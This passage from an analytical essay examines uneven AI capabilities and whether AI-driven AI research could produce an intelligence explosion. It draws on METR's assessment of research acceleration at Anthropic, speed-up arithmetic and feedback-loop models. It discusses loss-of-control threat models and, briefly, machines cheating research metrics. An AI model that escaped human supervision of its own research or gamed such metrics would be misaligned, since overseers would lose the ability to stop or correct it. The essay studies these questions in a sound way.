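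The unevenness is oldest in physical work. Moravec put movement and hand-eye coordination on the peaks of his landscape, and in February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel still listed manual dexterity and reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among the things that machines struggle with and people do easily. None of the successes described in this section required a machine to handle physical objects. A model can prove theorems, forecast elections and play poker entirely through text, so even perfect scores in all three would be poor evidence that a robot could clear a table.

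### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that uneven profiles like these should not surprise anyone. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls a machine a "savant system" if it far surpasses people in some respects and falls short in others. Schneider warned against waiting for a machine to behave like a normal adult before concluding that superintelligence is near. A chatbot that already surpasses people in some ways would have to get worse at those things to pass for a normal adult, so machines may never go through a stage of resembling one.

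Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the machine pattern "strange intelligence". Familiarity here means only resemblance to ourselves, and it comes in degrees. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food, move around and mate. Language models share none of those needs, and they process information very differently from a brain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect them to fail in different places than people do, even where their successes look the same as ours.

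Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre failure does not disprove a machine's high ability. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after somebody alters it in ways that people don't notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs never understood what they were labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

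In 2026, one failure could be a poor guide to a system's other abilities or to later results. Anyone who judged Gemini 3 Pro by its poker would have badly underestimated its chess, and the failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August was little help in predicting what happened in November. But a failure that does not disprove general ability can still be good evidence about similar tasks. After KataGo lost one large ring of stones, it was reasonable to expect it to lose rings of other shapes, and it did.

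The second rule is that an outstanding score on one type of task does not prove breadth, as chess and poker again show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that excellent performance on one type of task "cannot warrant" assumptions about abilities beyond it, which is right for an unfamiliar kind of system about which we know nothing else, but too strong for language models. We now have a large record of which of their scores go together, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict most of a new model's results fairly accurately from five of them. How far one may generalize from a score is an empirical question, since one can generalize quite far between ordinary benchmarks but hardly at all between chess and poker.

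They also predict that people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack as long as machines are built differently from brains, so savant systems are much likelier than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. Particular weaknesses have tended not to last. Schneider gave counting as an example of something chatbots found hard, and de Neufville remarks that models can now count the letters *r* in "strawberry". One closed gap does not refute the prediction that some will remain. But the prediction would come true even if people kept their lead in only a few minor tasks, which would not reassure anyone worried about losing control of machines.

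### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a December 2025 interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be best at everything and that any brain is somewhat specialized for its surroundings. But he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and pointed out that people who evolved as hunter-gatherers went on to invent chess and build airliners.

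LeCun answered with a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, an image is a string of a million bits, and a visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to every possible image. There are 2^1,000,000 images, or about 10^301,030, and each can get either answer, so the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power 10^301,030. He estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits are enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can carry out at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of these tasks, a vanishingly small share of the total.

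The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument applies to any machine anyone could build. A computer with a billion times as much memory as a brain would also manage a vanishingly small share. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the argument shows only that no mind is universal, which Hassabis had already granted. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

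Two months later he and three co-authors took the objection further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They proposed giving up general intelligence as a goal and aiming for systems that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that people do, and also at useful things people cannot do. This goal has the same difficulty as Bostrom's definition, because somebody still has to decide what counts as important.

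A person who plays an unfamiliar board game ten times usually gets better at it, but for a long time language models hardly improved. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs on EBR-bench, a test built on such a game. If that holds for other tasks, a weak first attempt will become a less reliable sign of what a model can do after a week of practice.

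### Closing gaps and new ones

One can read this history as Moravec's water rising. In forecasting, a clear human lead shrank to a near-tie in about a year. Systems went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving it in three months, and their ability to learn from practice rose from almost nothing to nearly the human level. Researchers did not have to invent a new kind of machine for each task, as they had for Go and poker. The leading model in the Game Arena was strong on every ability.

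The other reading is that machine and human abilities differ in kind, so new gaps will keep appearing. Researchers constantly publish tests on which the best models do badly, but this is compatible with either reading. The tests are a biased sample, because nobody designs a benchmark that every model already passes. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks that people can do and machines cannot, and that machines master half of the remaining ones each year. After six years about 16 are left, which is still enough for test designers to publish ten new failures, as they could in the first year.

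The way some gaps arise is better evidence for the second reading. A few years ago it would have been pointless to ask whether a model could write a competitive *StarCraft* bot in an hour or explain a 17-million-line proof. The models had to become good enough at one thing before their weakness at the next could show. If success keeps uncovering further tasks in this way, the list of things left to master is not fixed at 1,000, and halving it each year need not bring it near zero. The water picture also implies that a newer model should be at least as good as its predecessor everywhere, but Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at games while leading on Epoch AI's index.

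I think the rising-water metaphor describes the last two years better for tasks that a model can do through text, and that there is little basis for applying it to physical work. A fairer test would fix a list of tasks in advance and count how many machines still can't do some years later. The Metaculus series is close to such a test because it has made the same comparison since 2024, and the bots have nearly caught up. Epoch AI's 11 office tasks and the three *StarCraft* bots could also be used, because the failures are recorded and nobody yet knows how long they will last.

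## 2024 to 2026: whether superiority in AI research alone would be enough

A machine with uneven abilities could still start an intelligence explosion if it excelled at designing better machines. Good (1965) defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity. His argument depends on the premise that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", and the feedback loop he described uses only that one. jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* having only seen people cite Good's paper for the paragraph that contains this premise.

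### The argument reduced to one domain

Without the other activities, the argument has three steps.

1. Machines become better than people at AI research.
2. They build machines that are better still at AI research, and the process repeats.
3. The same research gives machines the other abilities that matter, such as strategy, persuasion and engineering.

Steps 1 and 2 don't require a single scale of intelligence or a machine that outperforms people in every domain. Ability in AI research takes the place of Chalmers's G, the ability that amplifies itself. But the argument still assumes that AI research behaves like one domain, so that a machine good at some of it will soon be good at the rest. It also assumes that progress in AI research brings ability in other domains, whereas AlphaGo Zero amplified its own skill at Go very quickly without gaining any other skill.

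AI systems are better at some parts of AI research than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of a set of published papers, and that fifteen months later they had practically mastered the test. Reproducing a result is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't require choosing a question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues found that AI agents working on open-ended research were weak in creativity and judgement, among other things. Narayanan adds that agents might overcome these limitations soon.

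The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends both assumptions in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because it has many measurable results, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that machines cannot cheat. Patel answered with a list of measures that should track general progress, including how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game.

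His own example casts some doubt on that list. With OpenAI's adapter, GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Yet Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do his video editor's job. A system can apparently score near the maximum on such a test while lacking much of what the test was meant to measure.

Patel has better evidence that AI research improves other abilities. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used to translate text and later proved useful for generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful in many other fields. Patel and a Princeton student also compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement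 in models' basic training than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and model-generated text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in any other field.

He therefore expects that machines good at AI research could compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a year, and that the resulting systems would be as general as people. But by his own account, the original progress left machines worse than people at almost everything. Repeating it in a year would probably produce far better models, but not necessarily one that can do a video editor's job, which may depend on data that nobody has recorded yet.

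### What happens if a fifth of the work stays slow

Even if machines are superb at most AI research tasks, the tasks they do less well limit the feedback loop. Suppose AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the 80 days' worth of work became instantaneous, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speed-up is at most five times. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

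| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Even enormous gains in speed make little difference overall when machines can do less than 80 per cent of the work, but they make a very large difference above 95 per cent. A research programme could therefore speed up only modestly for years while machines mastered one part of the work after another, then speed up greatly when they mastered the last few parts. Slow progress early on would be poor evidence of how fast research would go at the end.

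The calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody reorganizes the work, but researchers would have good reason to reorganize it. If writing code takes almost no time but experiments are still slow, they can spend more time choosing which experiments to run. The true limit may then be higher than the table indicates, though some experiments will still take just as long.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

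The best evidence on the actual speed-up comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures, which compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

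| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks at Anthropic | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later gain, or Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks less than its competitors do.

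The first three estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The argument about AI research doesn't need a single scale, but the published evidence for it relies on one. A smooth change in that scale's units could make the acceleration larger or smaller, though it would not remove a sharp bend in the line.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was still free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

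The redactions affect the two findings that matter most for an intelligence explosion. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too. METR's access makes both conclusions worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check whether a slow fifth of the work remains.

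### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out these tasks. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely by itself). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a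 high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it reached level 5.

Models from the same family did the work and graded it, so the grading may have been too generous. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would not produce it. The 378 detailed categories also show how much "AI research" covers, even inside one company.

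The share of work that Claude leads does not determine how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and left everything else unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times faster. If it instead did that part ten times faster and also doubled the speed of the remaining 74 per cent, research would go 2.5 times faster.

Narayanan expects no sudden change even if the share approaches 100 per cent. He compares it to software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He thinks AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will still do the work between tasks. His argument is a good reason not to read 26 per cent as a quarter of the way to an explosion. But if machines also learned to do the work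 between tasks, research would move to the bottom row of the earlier table, and the comparison with software engineering would no longer apply.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

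Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by people who can see the unpublished data, and it contains no new measurement.

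### From faster researchers to faster progress

As Cotra explains, if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half and only the methods improved faster, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

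Better methods in turn come from labour and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its old trend, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. She also allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to ten times as much, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, saying that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

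Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but researchers also use computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more of it. In Cotra's formula, if computing power for experiments had also tripled, tripling the speed would take only three times as much labour. Using slightly different weights, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent, compared with METR's 80.

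An intelligence explosion driven by AI research alone cannot count on the extra computers. Even if a machine can write a better program overnight, somebody still has to manufacture, buy and power the chips. One could argue that AI deserves some of the credit for what the computers contributed, because they were useful only once AI had made the researchers faster.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop in which AI improves AI would keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his mind only a little about the second. A doubling of speed rules out the view that experiments were already a severe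 bottleneck, but they could become one later. The conclusion about the present is also weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic was adding computers all along.

Davidson now thinks full automation of AI research will come sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Step 1 of the argument could come true without step 2.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

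Thorstad's objections, in the 2024 version of his paper, apply to the argument about AI research as much as to the original, because they concern growth and not the meaning of "intelligence". He argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that bottlenecks limit how fast a process can go, that hardware faces physical limits, and that exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. He considers sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim, and he found that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid improvement without giving a reason to expect it.

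Thorstad's point about chess depends on the choice of units, as do the claims it is meant to rebut, because a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. His objection about ideas is stronger, since Cotra's own calculation relies on the same effect. METR's assessment supplies some of the evidence that Thorstad found missing, but it covers about one year at one company, and his doubts are mainly about whether such growth can continue.

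Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. A loop sustains itself only if each gain in capability leads to another at least as large. If each further gain is one fifth as large as the last, an initial gain of 10 points brings 2 more, then 0.4 and so on, for a total of 12.5. If each is one tenth as large, the total is 11.1. The loop helps in both cases, but progress still depends almost entirely on whatever produced the first 10 points.

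In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's arguments that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had sped up while each unit of it cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

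The evidence now weighs against the claim that nothing has accelerated. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times faster than earlier kinds of model. METR's later estimate also indicated acceleration. However, a separate straight line for each kind of model fit Epoch AI's data best. A switch from one steady pace to a faster one is an acceleration but not a runaway process, and a new training method can cause it without any feedback loop.

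Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her forecast and Naam's differ so much because nobody knows with any precision how strong the feedback loop is or how quickly ideas get harder to find, and small differences in either have large effects. If each gain is 0.9 times the last, the total levels off at ten times the first gain, but if each is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he calls for better data. Anthropic has some data that would help but has not published it.

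### Whether an explosion is necessary

Smith now doubts that this is the right debate for people concerned about safety. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI was improving so quickly that it would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all dimensions, with or without a singularity. He is right that AI could become dangerous without a feedback loop. But his prediction assumes that every important ability will keep improving, and a loop confined to AI research might not improve them all. AI companies' priorities could widen the gap between research and other abilities. According to a post Smith reproduces, Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus and Pluribus, said that OpenAI ranks AI research by models above making models that sell.

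MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more detailed case for fast change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The number of human researchers grows slowly, so once machines match people at research, total research effort can grow as fast as AI does. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect growing AI capabilities to lead to a technology explosion and an industrial explosion.

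A simplified example shows how abruptly this could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers, and their number grows by 4 per cent a year. AI does the work of 10 researchers, and this grows tenfold a year because companies buy more chips and train better models. Total effort rises from 1,010 to 1,140 in the first year, to about 2,080 in the second and to about 11,100 in the third. Research effort therefore grows elevenfold in three years without any AI improving itself.

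The example adds human and machine researchers together, which is valid only if machines can do all of the work. If drug research needs a fixed number of trials in patients, 10,000 artificial chemists will still have to wait for the results. An industrial explosion, with machines building laboratories and robots, would remove some of these delays but not all. It would also require physical skills, and machines are still weak at these. The sceptics' argument about bottlenecks is therefore stronger against claims of a century of progress in medicine than against claims of fast progress in software.

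### Testing Altman's claim

Thorstad, Cotra and most others in this debate treat an intelligence explosion as a future possibility, but Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. It is unclear what evidence would show whether he is right.

Altman describes a single exponential curve with no tipping point, which makes it hard to test the claim that the singularity is under way in 2026. Something that doubles every year looks the same, in relative terms, from every point on its path. If the lack of a tipping point doesn't count against the claim in 2026, it wouldn't have counted against the same claim in 2016. Eden found that careful accounts of the singularity include a discontinuity in human history, which Altman's version leaves out.

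Other writers have proposed tests that could have a negative result. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has doubled the speed of progress, and by Cotra's reading it has. Narayanan looks for a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, and distinguishes this from handing over individual tasks. AI had not met this test in August 2026, since Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely by itself.

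In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that supporters usually make together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. METR's findings are evidence for the first claim. The second depends on whether AI research improves the abilities in which machines still lag behind people, and the third also depends on factories, laboratories and governments.

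By the usual definition, a singularity also requires technology to change faster than people can predict or control. Some advances have already become difficult to predict, as the sudden proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. But Anthropic's staff could still supervise, stop or redirect the research that Claude led, and Narayanan regards this human bottleneck as essential to keeping control.
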